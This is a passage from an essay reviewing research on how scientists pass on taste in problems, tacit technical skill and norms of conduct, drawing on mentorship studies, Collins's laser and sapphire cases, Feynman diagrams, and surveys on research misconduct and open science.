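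Some of the mentors later won a scientific prize. The researchers matched each future winner with other mentors who had similar records up to the year of the prize. They matched them on discipline, gender, year of first publication, number of papers, citations, h-index (a combined measure of papers and citations), standing of the journals, number of students, number of co-authors, topic expertise and university rank. They compared the students whom the future winners had trained before the prize with the students of the matched mentors. The prize could not have attracted better applicants to the future winners, because it had not yet been awarded.

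| What the student achieved | Raw ratio | Regression estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Won a scientific prize | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| Entered the US National Academy of Sciences | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Did both and ranked in the top 25% of the field for citations | 5.4 | 1.5 |

The raw ratio divides the success rate among future prizewinners' students by the rate among the other students. It hardly changes when the comparison includes only students who graduated at least ten years before the mentor's prize. The regression estimates also account for the student's citations and co-authors, how many students the mentor had, and whether the mentor belonged to the National Academy, among other factors.

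The smaller estimates are safer to quote, but they don't isolate the effect of training either. Adjusting for students' citations may hide part of a good mentor's benefit, as in the group-size study, and the model can't adjust for variables it omits. Ma and colleagues checked that the two groups of students started out alike. The students' first jobs were at universities of similar rank, and in a sample with IQ data, the groups' IQs did not differ significantly. But neither check covers taste, and a perceptive applicant may have chosen between two equally cited professors by noticing which one asked better questions.

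The results for the National Academy suggest another route to success. In that model, students whose mentors belonged to the Academy had roughly twice the odds of entering it, a stronger association than having a future prizewinner as mentor. Because existing members elect new ones, a mentor in the Academy could help by recommending a former student, although members may also be good mentors.

For about ten years after graduation, the future prizewinners' students published less than the others and received fewer citations, averaging 28 a year against 37, but they later pulled ahead. Ma and colleagues argue that this makes their overall finding conservative, since an early lead normally grows. One would also expect a slow start and a strong finish from people who had learned to choose harder and more important problems. However, the pattern would look much the same if the mentor's prize arrived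 around the time they pulled ahead and drew attention to former students.

The researchers suggest that future prizewinners pass on tacit knowledge, including how to select problems, frame questions and present results. They offer this as "a possible account". They measured a difference in success that remained after they had matched mentors on the visible record, but they did not measure tacit knowledge.

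### Whether to stay close to the mentor's topics

Ma and colleagues found that students were more likely to win prizes and enter the Academy when they worked on topics unlike their mentor's and wrote a small share of their papers with the mentor. This suggests that topics are not the main thing students inherit from a mentor.

The finding about joint papers is partly a result of how the share is calculated. Suppose two students each write ten papers with their mentor. One stops at 20 papers and the other goes on to write 200, so joint papers make up 50% of the first student's work and 5% of the second's. The second student is also more likely to win a prize, but the low share is a result of the long career, not a cause of it. The same may be true of topics, since a scientist who stays active for 40 years has more time to move away from the mentor's.

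Ding, Liu and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Advisor–Advisee Research Overlap and Its Implications for Scientists' Early-Career Performance*. They studied 11,289 scientists who trained under 5,632 mentors between 1985 and 2009 and became biomedical faculty at American research universities. In their first ten years as professors, those whose research overlapped more with their mentor's were more likely to win an R01, the main grant that the US National Institutes of Health gives to individual researchers. They also won more R01s and more funding, published more, and were cited more. Overlap had no relation to how disruptive their papers were, meaning how much later authors cited a paper instead of the earlier work it built on.

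The two studies could be reconciled if familiar topics brought rewards quickly and new ones slowly, but their results give this explanation little support. The future prizewinners' students did start slowly, but the first study compared them with other mentors' students, rather than comparing students who changed topics with students who kept them. They pulled ahead about ten years after their doctorates. Ding and colleagues also covered ten years, but began counting when their scientists became professors, typically after several years of postdoctoral work, so their period extends past the point at which the first study's students pulled ahead. Time could still matter, because major prizes often come later than that, but neither study followed the same people's topics and rewards through both periods.

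Differences in who was studied explain less than one might expect. Ding and colleagues studied only people who became professors. If leaving the mentor's topics is risky, those who did so and still got a post were probably unusually able. That should have made independence look better among new professors, yet those whose topics overlapped more with their mentor's did better. The field may matter more. A biomedical researcher who changes topic may need new equipment, cell lines and collaborators, while a mathematician needs much less. Ma and colleagues' main model pools biomedicine with mathematics, physics and chemistry.

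The findings probably differ because the studies measured different outcomes, and because of how Ma and colleagues' model treats citations. A panel awarding a grant wants evidence that the applicant can do the work, and a record on the mentor's topic supplies it. A prize committee has to decide whose achievement it is honouring, and a former student who works on the mentor's topic may have to share the credit. Ma and colleagues' model also holds the student's citations constant, so its result is that among students whose work was equally cited, those on topics of their own won more prizes. Both findings would be correct if overlap with the mentor's topic raises citations, as Ding and colleagues found, while distinctiveness brings more honour for the same number of citations.

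Both teams also invoke tacit knowledge. Ma and colleagues suppose that students can use it on new topics, which would explain why independent students succeed. Ding and colleagues compared fields of different maturity and mentors of different status, and concluded that students absorb more of it when they stay close to their mentor's topics. Both accounts could be right if they mean different things by the term, such as a general sense of what is worth doing and a detailed feel for one subject. But tacit knowledge can explain success both near the mentor's topics and far from them, so the idea has not yet passed a test in either study.

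### Learning from two different mentors

Both studies treat each student as having one mentor, whom the student either resembles or moves away from. But many scientists have a doctoral mentor and then a postdoctoral one, and they can stay close to both without copying either. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) examined 18,856 life scientists who had both kinds of mentor, most of them in neuroscience.

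The researchers compared people by the wording of their abstracts. They used a computer to count the words, give more weight to those that are rare elsewhere, and turn the counts into a position in a space where similar papers lie close together. They used only papers from before the end of postdoctoral training, which avoids the problem with long careers. They also left out papers that the people being compared had written together, so that two people wouldn't look similar merely because they shared a paper. They counted a student as continuing in academia if the student later trained at least one person, which 60% of students never did.

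Students were more likely to continue when their work was closer to each mentor's and when the two mentors' work was less alike. A student could meet both conditions by, for example, applying one mentor's mathematical models to the other's recordings of nerve cells.

Liénard and colleagues call this intellectual synthesis, and it may well involve taste, because someone has to see that the two bodies of work belong together. They also point out that dissimilar mentors know different people, which gives the student more places to look for a job. The mentors' training records predicted students' careers better than the similarity between papers did. The student's odds of continuing rose by 8.9% for each additional person per decade that the postdoctoral mentor trained.

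In mathematics and neighbouring fields, the mixture looks riskier. Wuestman and colleagues studied 9,296 people who earned doctorates between 1945 and 2000 under two mentors. They had no text to compare, so they used the family tree. If *d* is the number of steps from one mentor to the other through their nearest common ancestor, the diversity of the pair is

diversity = 1 − 1/*d*

If one mentor trained the other, *d* is 1 and diversity is 0. Two mentors who trained under the same person are two steps apart, so their diversity is 0.5. Pairs with no common ancestor on record have a diversity of 1, and they made up 44% of the total.

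Moving from 0 to 1 on this scale raised the expected number of students trained by 7.4% for people who reached a position to train any. It also raised the odds of never training anyone by 13.5%. The researchers describe diverse supervision as a high-risk, high-gain strategy.

The gain and the risk of having unrelated mentors nearly cancel out. If 50 of 100 people with closely related mentors went on to train ten students each, they would train 500 in all. With entirely unrelated mentors, the odds of training nobody would rise from 1 to 1.135, so about 47 people would train 10.74 students each, for a total of roughly 503. The spread of outcomes widens slightly while the average barely changes. The added risk is also close to the limit of what the data can distinguish from chance.

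Having a second mentor mattered much more than how different the two mentors were. In the larger set of 95,502 scientists, each additional mentor lowered a scientist's odds of training no students by 27.5% and raised the expected number of students by 29%. Wuestman and colleagues acknowledge that stronger students may get to work with more mentors, although they think this effect is small.

Liénard and colleagues found that having dissimilar mentors improved the odds of staying in academia, while Wuestman and colleagues found that it worsened them. Part of the reason is that they measured dissimilarity differently. Wuestman and colleagues used distance in the academic family tree, but two mathematicians with no common ancestor may work on the same equation, and two with the same mentor may work on very different problems. When Liénard and colleagues tried this measure, it predicted little,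 except that students whose mentors were very closely related seemed to do worse. The order of training may also matter, since the scientists in Liénard's study learned from one mentor and then another, whereas most of the mathematicians had to satisfy two at once.

### Measuring taste instead of success

These studies measured judgement about problems only indirectly, through prizes, grants, citations, students and topics, all of which also depend on other things. Topics are an especially poor measure. A student who spends a career on the mentor's subject may have learned which subjects get funded but not which questions matter, while leaving the subject at once may be what the mentor would have done. Axelrod, for example, left Brodie's work on painkillers for nerve chemistry, but the move was in Brodie's style.

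The laureates' recollections and the pharmacologists' history make it reasonable to think that taste passes from mentor to student and can outlast a change of subject. They don't show how often this happens, or how much of that taste the student already had before meeting the mentor. The large studies show that certain mentors' students do better, though the advantage shrinks considerably in stricter comparisons.

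Researchers could test directly whether mentors pass on their taste in problems. They could collect descriptions of real projects at an early stage, wait until it was clear which had succeeded, and ask new doctoral students to rank the descriptions without knowing the results. The students' mentors would rank them too. After several years of training, the students would rank a new set that included projects from outside their mentor's field. If their rankings had moved towards their own mentor's more than towards other mentors', that would be good evidence that the mentor had passed on taste. Anthropic's test of research judgement, in which models proposed the next step at points where a researcher had gone wrong, is a partial version for AI, because it scores the quality of the suggestion but doesn't test whether the model got its judgement from a predecessor.

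Such a test would need two scores, one for how well the student's choices matched the mentor's and one for how well they matched the projects' outcomes. A student who copied the mentor perfectly would repeat the mentor's mistakes. A student who surpassed the mentor would agree on the good choices and differ on the bad ones, and so would score lower on agreement with the mentor than the perfect copy. Mentors may be poor judges of which students have surpassed them. Ma and colleagues cite an older study of 62 highly productive mentors who, when asked to name their most successful students, overwhelmingly chose those whose careers were essentially the same as their own.

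## Passing on methods and unwritten skill

Methods are easier to study than taste, because anyone can see whether an apparatus works. The researchers who compared prizewinning mentors with others assumed that students had acquired tacit knowledge from their mentors, but never observed this happening. Sociologists of science have come closer to observing it by following one technique from laboratory to laboratory and asking each group how it learned to make the technique work.

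### A laser that nobody could build from the papers

Early in 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, short for "transversely excited atmospheric". It used carbon dioxide at ordinary air pressure, and nobody else had got a gas laser to work above about half that. At high pressure, electricity tends to jump through a gas as a spark instead of spreading evenly. The Canadians prevented sparks by sending very short pulses of electricity across the tube rather than along it. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

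In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how the design reached Britain. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at each, and later at the North American laboratories involved. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even counting unpublished drafts and internal reports, though several had tried. The groups that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that had a working laser. Twice, people told Collins that they had tried and failed to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

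Some of the gaps in the papers were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that an article was "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough to let anyone else do it. Competing groups answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered no other information.

Other gaps arose because the writer had no reason to think a detail mattered. In an interview, Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins describes the wire between the top electrode and the capacitor, which stores the charge for each pulse. A circuit diagram shows that the two are connected, but not that the wire must be short. A builder with only the diagram would naturally stand the heavy capacitor on the bench. That requires a longer wire, whose inductance (its opposition to rapid changes in current) is too high for the laser to work. Someone who had seen a working laser would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor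 up near the electrode.

Instructions could also be too strict. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A group that took this seriously could not make the electrodes, and Collins estimates that talking to its neighbours would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000. Another British group had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American group had built one using lengths of aluminium banister rail as electrodes.

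The study is small, and the rivalry makes it harder to interpret. A group that failed may have lacked facts that someone withheld rather than facts that nobody could write down. Collins also chose a new experimental field partly because missing knowledge would be easy to see there. But secrecy doesn't explain the banister rail, and the builders were often unsure why their lasers worked; one had four theories that contradicted each other.

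### Twenty years of doubt about sapphire

Missing know-how can also make a true result look false. From about 1980, Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University reported that sapphire crystals go on vibrating for an exceptionally long time. This interested physicists who were designing mirrors for gravitational-wave detectors. The usual measure is the quality factor, *Q*. If a crystal vibrates *f* times a second, its vibration shrinks to about 37% of its original size after a time of

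τ = *Q*/(π*f*)

The crystals in these experiments vibrated about 40,000 times a second. At Moscow's highest figure, a *Q* of 4 × 10⁸, the vibration would take about 53 minutes to shrink that far. Until 1999, nobody outside Moscow had measured a *Q* above about 5 × 10⁷, which corresponds to under seven minutes.

Most mistakes in this experiment lower the reading. The crystal hangs from a loop of thread in a vacuum chamber, and it loses energy to the thread, the clamp and the remaining air as well as internally. These losses add up:

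1/*Q*(measured) = 1/*Q*(crystal) + 1/*Q*(everything else)

If the crystal's true *Q* was 4 × 10⁸ and the measured value was 5 × 10⁷, the apparatus caused seven-eighths of the loss. The Western readings were therefore compatible with Moscow's result, but would also be expected if the Russians were wrong.

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes how a group at Glasgow University came to trust Russian measurements of the Q of sapphire. In the summer of 1998, some of its members spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading, but the Scots were convinced, largely because they had seen how carefully the Russians worked. In Glasgow, Checkhov correctly predicted which adjustments would improve a reading and which would spoil it.

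That trust survived a severe test. Checkhov had left a crystal behind, and the Scots spent three weeks trying 20 ways of hanging it without measuring a *Q* much above 2 × 10⁷. When they told him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and said the crystal was not as good as he had thought. He returned in 1999 with another, and after a week's work they measured a *Q* of over 10⁸. A member of the Glasgow group then repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

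Their trust in the Russians kept the Scots working long enough to learn the method, but it would have kept them working just as long if the Russians had been wrong. Later measurements justified that trust. Personal contact was not strictly necessary, since an Australian group briefly reported its own replication in July 1999, but that was about 20 years after the Russian claim.

Checkhov hung his crystals on much shorter threads than the Scots did, and he pumped out the chamber for half as long on trial runs. He used fine silk instead of piano wire, and greased it with lard or by running it across his nose or behind his ear. The Moscow group's book had mentioned pork fat, but words could not convey the right amount. Above all, the Scots learned patience. They had been tempted to accept a *Q* when several runs in a morning gave the same value, but Checkhov would go on making tiny changes for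 days before he believed it.

Collins distinguishes five kinds of knowledge that people can pass on in person when written instructions fail:

| Kind | Why the instructions lack it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The expert withholds it, or the journal has no room | Tricks that laser builders kept from rivals |
| Mismatched salience | The expert doesn't think to mention it, and the learner doesn't know to ask | The very short thread |
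| Ostensive | The expert can show it but not describe it | How much grease is enough |
| Unrecognised | Neither person knows that it matters | The properties of Stradivari's varnish, until recently |
| Uncognizable | People can do it without knowing how | Speaking a native language grammatically |

Better papers would help with some of these. Collins suggests that experimenters report how many runs they needed before their first success and how many they need now, so that readers know how long to persevere.

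### One diagram, several meanings

A technique can also spread widely and change as it spreads. In 1948, the American physicist Richard Feynman introduced line drawings to simplify calculations in quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and charged particles interact. Two electrons can repel each other by exchanging one photon (a particle of light), or two, or more. The full calculation adds up all these possibilities, and each diagram stands for one term in the sum. Each extra photon makes a term roughly 137 times smaller, so physicists can leave out terms with more than a few photons.

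In *Physics and Feynman's Diagrams*, Kaiser argues that theoretical physics takes practised skill, much as laboratory work does. The physicist George Gamow joked that he liked being able to work lying on a couch with his eyes closed, which Kaiser considers a bad model of the field. Feynman's first presentation of his diagrams baffled most of the audience. Freeman Dyson, who had talked with him at length at Cornell, worked out explicit rules for using them, which he published in 1949. Dyson also taught the diagrams in person at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Young theorists spent a year or two there, then took posts elsewhere and taught the diagrams to their own students.

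Unlike the laser papers, Dyson's articles contained rules that a determined reader could follow. Personal teaching still did much to spread the diagrams by showing people which problems the rules were good for. But the young theorists who came to the Institute were also unusually likely to want the diagrams, so teaching alone doesn't explain the pattern of their spread.

From the start, Feynman thought of the diagrams as pictures of what particles do, while Dyson treated them as an aid to writing down the right terms. In his book *Drawing Theories Apart*, Kaiser traces these differences into the next generation. At Columbia, Norman Kroll's students used the diagrams as bookkeeping for long, precise calculations. At Rochester, Robert Marshak's students used them to keep track of mesons, short-lived particles involved in nuclear forces. Physicists around Hans Bethe adapted them to matter made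 of many interacting particles.

The original justification failed for the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. The force is so strong that terms with more exchanges can be larger, not smaller, so the first few terms don't give a reliable answer. Feynman himself warned Enrico Fermi in 1951 not to believe such calculations for mesons.

Physicists went on drawing the diagrams anyway. At Berkeley, Geoffrey Chew wanted to abandon the field theory from which Dyson had derived the rules, yet he kept the diagrams. He used them to find the points where the formula for a collision becomes infinite. These points show which particles can appear in the collision. He also held that no particle was more elementary than any other, a view known as nuclear democracy. *Tools without Theories*, Smeenk's review of Kaiser's book, takes its title from this separation of tool from theory.

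Chew's students kept using Feynman's diagrams but changed what they concluded from them and which calculations they refused to trust. Someone who only counted diagrams in journals would miss this change and conclude that the method had passed on almost intact. The change let physicists attack problems for which Feynman's original method was useless.

### Learning from worked examples

The philosopher and historian Thomas Kuhn offered an explanation of how people with similar training can diverge like this. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), and especially in a postscript of 1969, he argued that students learn a science largely through exemplars, solved problems that the field accepts as models. Students can't use Newton's second law, *F* = *ma*, just by memorising it. They meet it as *mg* = *m*(d²*s*/d*t*²) for a falling body, and as *mg* sin θ = −*ml*(d²θ/d*t*²) for a pendulum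 of length *l*. With practice they come to see an unfamiliar problem as resembling one they have solved, so they know which forces to look for.

Collins makes a related point about algebra. A pupil has to know that *x* means the same in chalk as in ink, but that it may stand for something else in the next equation. One could list such rules indefinitely, and the list would still only record past uses.

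Students who learn from the same examples will agree on cases that resemble them. But two students who solve every problem in the textbook may have noticed different features of those problems. As long as the features occur together, the students will give the same answers and nobody will see the difference. They will disagree when a new case has one feature without the other.

Kuhn describes an investigator who asked a distinguished physicist and an eminent chemist whether a single helium atom was a molecule. The chemist said yes, because it behaves like one in the kinetic theory of gases. The physicist said no, because it doesn't produce a molecular spectrum, the pattern of light characteristic of a molecule. The two would have agreed about oxygen gas, which passes both tests.

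This argument rests on illustrations and doesn't measure how often trained people diverge, but Feynman's diagrams fit it well. For electrons and photons, a diagram showed which particles took part and also stood for a term in a series whose terms got smaller. Physicists could rely on either feature and reach the same results. The two features no longer went together when physicists studied the strong force, so they had to decide which one they had been using.

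### When experienced people leave

A skill that nobody has written down can disappear when the people who have it retire. In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie reports interviews he and Graham Spinardi did with nuclear weapons designers at Los Alamos and Livermore, the two American design laboratories. The designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but still relied on judgement to decide which results to trust and whether a scratch on a component mattered. A newcomer needed about five years to become useful and learned by working alongside senior designers. One interviewee had tried to put all this knowledge into a classified textbook and found that he couldn't. Estimates of the number of fully experienced designers in the late 1980s ranged from about 50 to 70.

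The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons for about three years from 1958. Some senior staff left towards the end of the pause, and designers came to trust their programs more, even though they had no tests to check them against. After testing resumed, an explosion showed that the designers had severely underestimated the effects of ageing, which cast doubt on many weapons in the stockpile.

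MacKenzie and Spinardi thought a permanent test ban could lead to the "accidental uninvention" of nuclear weapons. Designers who had seen their predictions fail would retire, leaving successors who had never had that experience to judge ageing weapons. The warning rests partly on testimony from designers who had reasons to oppose a ban. But MacKenzie notes that the minority of designers who favoured a ban did not deny the importance of tacit knowledge.

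Something similar did happen in manufacturing with Fogbank, a classified material used in some American warheads. The United States stopped making it in the early 1990s and dismantled the plant. In 2000 it decided to start again, and the job fell to the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the stockpile. According to a Los Alamos journal article cited in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, most of the people who had made Fogbank were no longer available, so staff reconstructed the process from historical records. The article attributes the problems with the new material to modern purification, which removed an impurity the product needed. The original workers had never known the impurity was necessary.

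The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that NNSA spent $69 million on the problem and that the first refurbished warhead was delayed by a year. It also concluded that the agency had lost the knowledge of how to make Fogbank. NNSA denied this in a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), but acknowledged that losing experienced staff had made the work harder. The two positions are closer than they sound, because an agency can still have the instructions for making a material after it has lost the skill to follow them.

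### Reinvention and better records

NNSA was making Fogbank again by the spring of 2008, so lost skills can sometimes be recovered. People can even work out much of a method without a teacher. In the 1960s, Livermore asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. They finished a design in 1967 after three years of part-time work, as described in Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*.

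But the three never had to build it, and physicists had previously underestimated how hard building a bomb would be. MacKenzie recounts that Eugene Wigner advised a friend not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be easy once the nuclear material was available. An early plan provided for 43 people, including secretaries, but the technical staff grew to about 3,000.

The Soviet Union obtained a detailed description of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but still took four years to build its version, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Britain also set out to copy the American bomb, with help from scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, but it took five years and ended up changing the design.

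These times are a crude measure of missing skill, because both countries also had to produce their own nuclear material and Britain had fewer resources. Three of the four countries that later moved from atomic to hydrogen bombs did so faster than the United States, so unwritten skill seems to have mattered less at that stage. Still, the record shows that detailed instructions can save much less work than their owners expect.

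Instruments and software can make a skill unnecessary, or at least easier to share. Computers replaced the women who did much of the wartime arithmetic at Los Alamos on mechanical calculators, and two firms were manufacturing the TEA laser within a few years of its announcement. But buying equipment doesn't always make up for a lack of skill. Iraq bought advanced furnaces, cameras and software for its weapons programme, but it was short of skilled people and had no bomb by 1991. An Israeli air raid in 1981 had also set the programme back.

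AI has made old records much more useful. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes Terrier, a chatbot that lets researchers search more than two million documents. The programme's manager estimates that one person would have needed about 2,000 years to catalogue the laboratory's archive. Terrier may well find a forgotten report that solves a researcher's problem. It cannot retrieve what nobody recorded, such as the importance of Fogbank's impurity, although it might help a researcher infer that from old batch records. The laboratory still relies on mentoring for lessons that aren't in its manuals or databases.

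### Handing on a value in writing

The laser builders knew when they had failed, but someone who misreads a written value may not. Suppose a retiring scientist leaves her successor the instruction "report your failures". He lists every failed experiment but omits the five statistical analyses he tried before one gave a clear result, because he doesn't realize they count. He believes he is following her principle, and nothing shows him otherwise. If she had worked beside him on a paper, she would probably have noticed. The laser study also suggests that a mentor should practise the principle herself. People who had only the details couldn't teach the skill, though Collins heard of only two such attempts.

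The sapphire case shows how much can depend on words of degree. Checkhov and the Scots would both have agreed that scientists should check a result thoroughly before reporting it, but the Scots would have stopped after a morning and Checkhov would have continued for days. Records of how much checking particular results received would convey the standard better than the word "thoroughly". The visits also suggest that a learner who trusts a mentor will persist with a demanding practice before seeing the point of it, though the same trust could preserve the mentor's mistakes.

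As with Feynman's diagrams, a lineage could repeat a principle word for word while using it differently. One generation might understand honesty as leaving people with an accurate picture, and the next as never stating a falsehood. The two would behave alike in most conversations but differ when a true but selective answer could mislead someone. Kuhn's account implies that teachers should include such cases among their worked examples and test learners on new ones.

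A company that gives its model a written constitution has an advantage over the laser builders, because the model has already learned from a vast number of examples how people use words like "honest". Similarly, the Moscow and Glasgow groups could build on their shared scientific language. But that background helps most in situations people have already written about, and a more capable successor is likely to face situations they haven't.

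The weapons designers' experience suggests that a value can weaken unnoticed if nobody has to act on it for a long time. Written principles and records of past decisions would help people restore it, as old records helped NNSA. But NNSA knew what it was missing, wanted it back and could test each new batch. A generation that had lost a value might see nothing to restore, so someone who still holds the value has to help check whether it has been lost.

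## Passing on norms of conduct

A student's success is poor evidence that a norm has passed on, because a scientist who hides failed experiments can still have a long and distinguished career. Success is better evidence that technical knowledge has passed on, since a laser that lacks some vital detail won't work. To study norms, researchers have to ask scientists what they believe, observe what they do, or find out what others think of them, and these methods often give different results. Someone may sincerely believe in sharing data but never get round to it, and a laboratory may keep a reputation for secrecy long after its habits have changed. Scientists' reports of their own conduct are weaker evidence than observation, because people forget things and flatter themselves.

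### Merton's norms and Mitroff's counter-norms

In 1942, the American sociologist Robert Merton described four norms of science, which he inferred from scientists' writings and from their indignation when somebody broke the rules. In a passage quoted in *The Normative Orientations of Climate Scientists* (Bray and von Storch, 2014), he argued that the norms bind scientists not only because they are efficient but also "because they are believed right and good", which makes them close to values.

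In 1974, Ian Mitroff published a study of 42 scientists who had worked on the lunar rocks from the Apollo missions. He argued that each of Merton's norms has an opposite, a counter-norm, which scientists also use to justify what they do. Bray and von Storch define the pairs roughly as follows, as does *Where telescopes cannot (yet) see* (2017), a paper on how artists pictured the Moon:

| Merton's norm | Counter-norm |
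|---|---|
| Communism, or communality: findings belong to the whole scientific community | Solitariness: scientists may control their findings and keep them secret, at least until publication |
| Universalism: impersonal criteria decide whether a claim is accepted | Particularism: it matters who is making the claim |
| Disinterestedness: scientists put the growth of knowledge before personal gain | Interestedness: scientists serve their own interests and those of their group |
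| Organised scepticism: scientists scrutinise every claim, including their own | Organised dogmatism: scientists believe firmly in their own findings and doubt other people's |

Mitroff thought science needed both sets of norms, and the sapphire measurements support him. The Moscow group stood by results that nobody else could match, which looks like dogmatism. The Glasgow physicists persisted partly because they trusted the Russians, which is particularism. Both groups turned out to be right. A mentor therefore has to convey when each norm applies, which is harder than passing on a list of four ideals.

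### What scientists endorse and what they think others do

Anderson, Martinson and De Vries (2007), in *Normative dissonance in science*, analysed survey responses from 3,247 early- and mid-career scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health. They compared the ideals these scientists endorsed with how they described their own conduct and that of other scientists. Most subscribed to the norms. They admitted to falling short themselves, but thought other scientists typically fell further short. On average, they thought other scientists' conduct was closer to the counter-norms than to the norms.

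The survey measured what respondents said they believed, how they said they behaved, and how they thought their colleagues behaved, but not how anyone actually behaved. If the respondents were typical scientists, they must have been overrating their own conduct, underrating their colleagues', or both.

Some evidence suggests that scientists underrate one another. *Survey of open science practices and attitudes in the social sciences* asked social scientists to estimate how many people in their discipline posted data or code online, or registered their hypotheses before a study. Their estimates were consistently lower than the share of respondents who said they had done these things. The comparison is a little generous to the profession, since someone who posted one dataset years ago counts as having done so.

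Bad conduct may also be more memorable. *Who Believes in the Storybook Image of the Scientist?* cites a meta-analysis in which over 14% of scientists said they had witnessed serious misconduct by peers. The share who commit it could be smaller, because several colleagues may witness the same fabrication.

Students may act on these beliefs even when the beliefs are false. A newcomer who thinks everybody hides awkward results has less reason to report their own, so a norm could weaken even if the older generation mostly followed it.

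Some norms have more support than others. Bray and von Storch surveyed climate scientists and received 286 replies, a response rate of about 7%. Most respondents favoured giving other scientists access to their data after publication, but they disagreed about whether scientists had a right to keep initial findings secret until then.

Disinterestedness has the weakest support of Merton's norms. In *Investigating the links between questionable research practices, scientific norms and organisational culture*, a small majority of researchers thought scientists should change their research interests to get funding. *Why researchers cut corners* describes a survey with five questions on each norm. A factor analysis, which looks for questions that people answer in similar ways, found coherent groups for the other three norms but not for disinterestedness. If a student doesn't learn disinterestedness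 from a mentor, the mentor may never have firmly believed in it.

Both studies measured stated belief. So did Kardash and Edwards's comparison of 63 undergraduate interns with their mentors, which Gilmore (2023) quotes in his course notes *Adherence to norms and counter-norms*. The mentors endorsed the norms more strongly than the interns did, yet they thought real scientists behaved more in line with the counter-norms. Perhaps interns come to share their mentors' ideals as they train, or perhaps those who don't share them leave science.

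### Advice on ethics and advice on survival

*What do mentoring and training in the responsible conduct of research have …* (Anderson and colleagues, 2007) analysed the same 3,247 scientists' answers to questions about their training. The 2002 survey went to 4,160 early-career and 3,600 mid-career researchers, with adjusted response rates of 43% and 52%. It covered eight categories of problematic behaviour, including mishandling data, misusing funds and cutting corners. The analysis adjusted for gender, field, type of doctorate and whether the degree came from abroad.

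Early-career scientists had lower odds of misbehaving if their mentors had helped them with ethics, research or personal matters, and higher odds if their mentors had advised them on finances or professional survival. Among mid-career scientists, only mentoring on ethics made a difference, and only to breaches of policy.

Formal courses had mixed results. Early-career scientists with training in research ethics reported more problems with data than those without it. Mid-career scientists who had been taught ethics both in separate courses and within other teaching reported fewer problems in three categories. A course may make people quicker to recognise and admit their own lapses, which would make the trained group look worse in a self-report survey.

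One interpretation is that mentors pass on norms very effectively, but sometimes pass on counter-norms too. A mentor who explains how to survive may teach a student to protect results from rivals and publish before checking everything. Another is that young scientists who are about to lose their jobs are both more likely to ask for such advice and more tempted to cut corners. The survey covered a single point in time, so it can't separate these explanations. It does show that asking whether someone "had a mentor" is too crude, since the effects of helpful and harmful mentoring could cancel out in the average.

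### Mentors of trainees who committed misconduct

*Mentoring and Research Misconduct* (Wright, Titus and Cornelison, 2008) has better evidence of actual conduct. It uses the files of the Office of Research Integrity, the US federal office that oversees investigations of misconduct in biomedical and behavioural research. According to Brainard's (2008) Chronicle of Higher Education report, *Scientists Who Cheated Had Mentors Who Failed to Supervise Them*, the files concerned 45 trainees in cases closed between 1990 and 2004. Most were postdoctoral researchers, and most had confessed.

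Almost three-quarters of the mentors had never looked at the trainee's raw data, and two-thirds had set no standards for research, such as how to keep a laboratory notebook. Mentors who neglected one of these tasks tended to neglect the other. More than half of the trainees described stress in their confessions, but the researchers found no convincing evidence that mentors had caused it.

Wright and colleagues acknowledge that their study had no comparison group of honest trainees. If three-quarters of honest trainees' mentors had also never looked at raw data, the finding would not help explain the misconduct. If only a quarter had never looked, trainees whose mentors never looked would have been nine times as likely to end up in the files, since (0.75/0.25) ÷ (0.25/0.75) = 9. Even then, mentors who check data may catch fabrication early and deal with it quietly, so it never reaches the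 federal office.

A mentor can also review raw data without passing on honesty. A trainee who records results truthfully only because the mentor will see them may stop when the supervision ends. Frederick Grinnell, a cell biologist who founded an ethics programme at his university, told Brainard that he doubted the value of spot checks, which would take a lot of time. He routinely discussed data with the five people in his laboratory, so a fabricator would have had to keep a false story consistent from week to week. Such conversations might teach honesty as well as enforce it, though he offered no data to show this.

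Ned Feder and Walter Stewart, who had campaigned against scientific misconduct while working at the NIH, wrote that junior scientists could see the rewards some of their leaders gained from "calculated, cautious dishonesty", and that no amount of tutoring or supervision would fix this. They blamed incentives, but they also assumed that students learn from what their mentors do. If they are right, a mentor's lessons in ethics fail because students follow the mentor's example instead.

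### Sharing data and publishing openly

Haven, Abunijela and colleagues (2023), in *Biomedical supervisors' role modeling of open science practices*, used published papers to test whether mentors' example influences their doctoral students. They studied 211 student-mentor pairs at four Dutch university medical centres, covering 2,062 papers. The students had defended their theses in 2022 or late 2021. To avoid counting the same work twice, the researchers excluded mentors' papers that the student had co-written.

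The researchers checked for open access, which means that anyone can read a paper without paying, and open data, which means that other scientists can download the data behind it. Software searched the papers for data-sharing statements, and the researchers then checked by hand whether the data were available. Nearly half of the papers the software flagged failed this check, so a written promise to share data can be a poor measure of conduct.

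The main results are odds ratios, where a ratio of 2 means that a student's paper had twice the odds of being open if the mentor followed the practice. The open access results compare mentors above and below the national average of 76%, and the open data results compare mentors who had shared data at least once with those who never had.

| Practice | Share of all papers | Odds ratio | Odds ratio after adjusting for institution (95% interval) |
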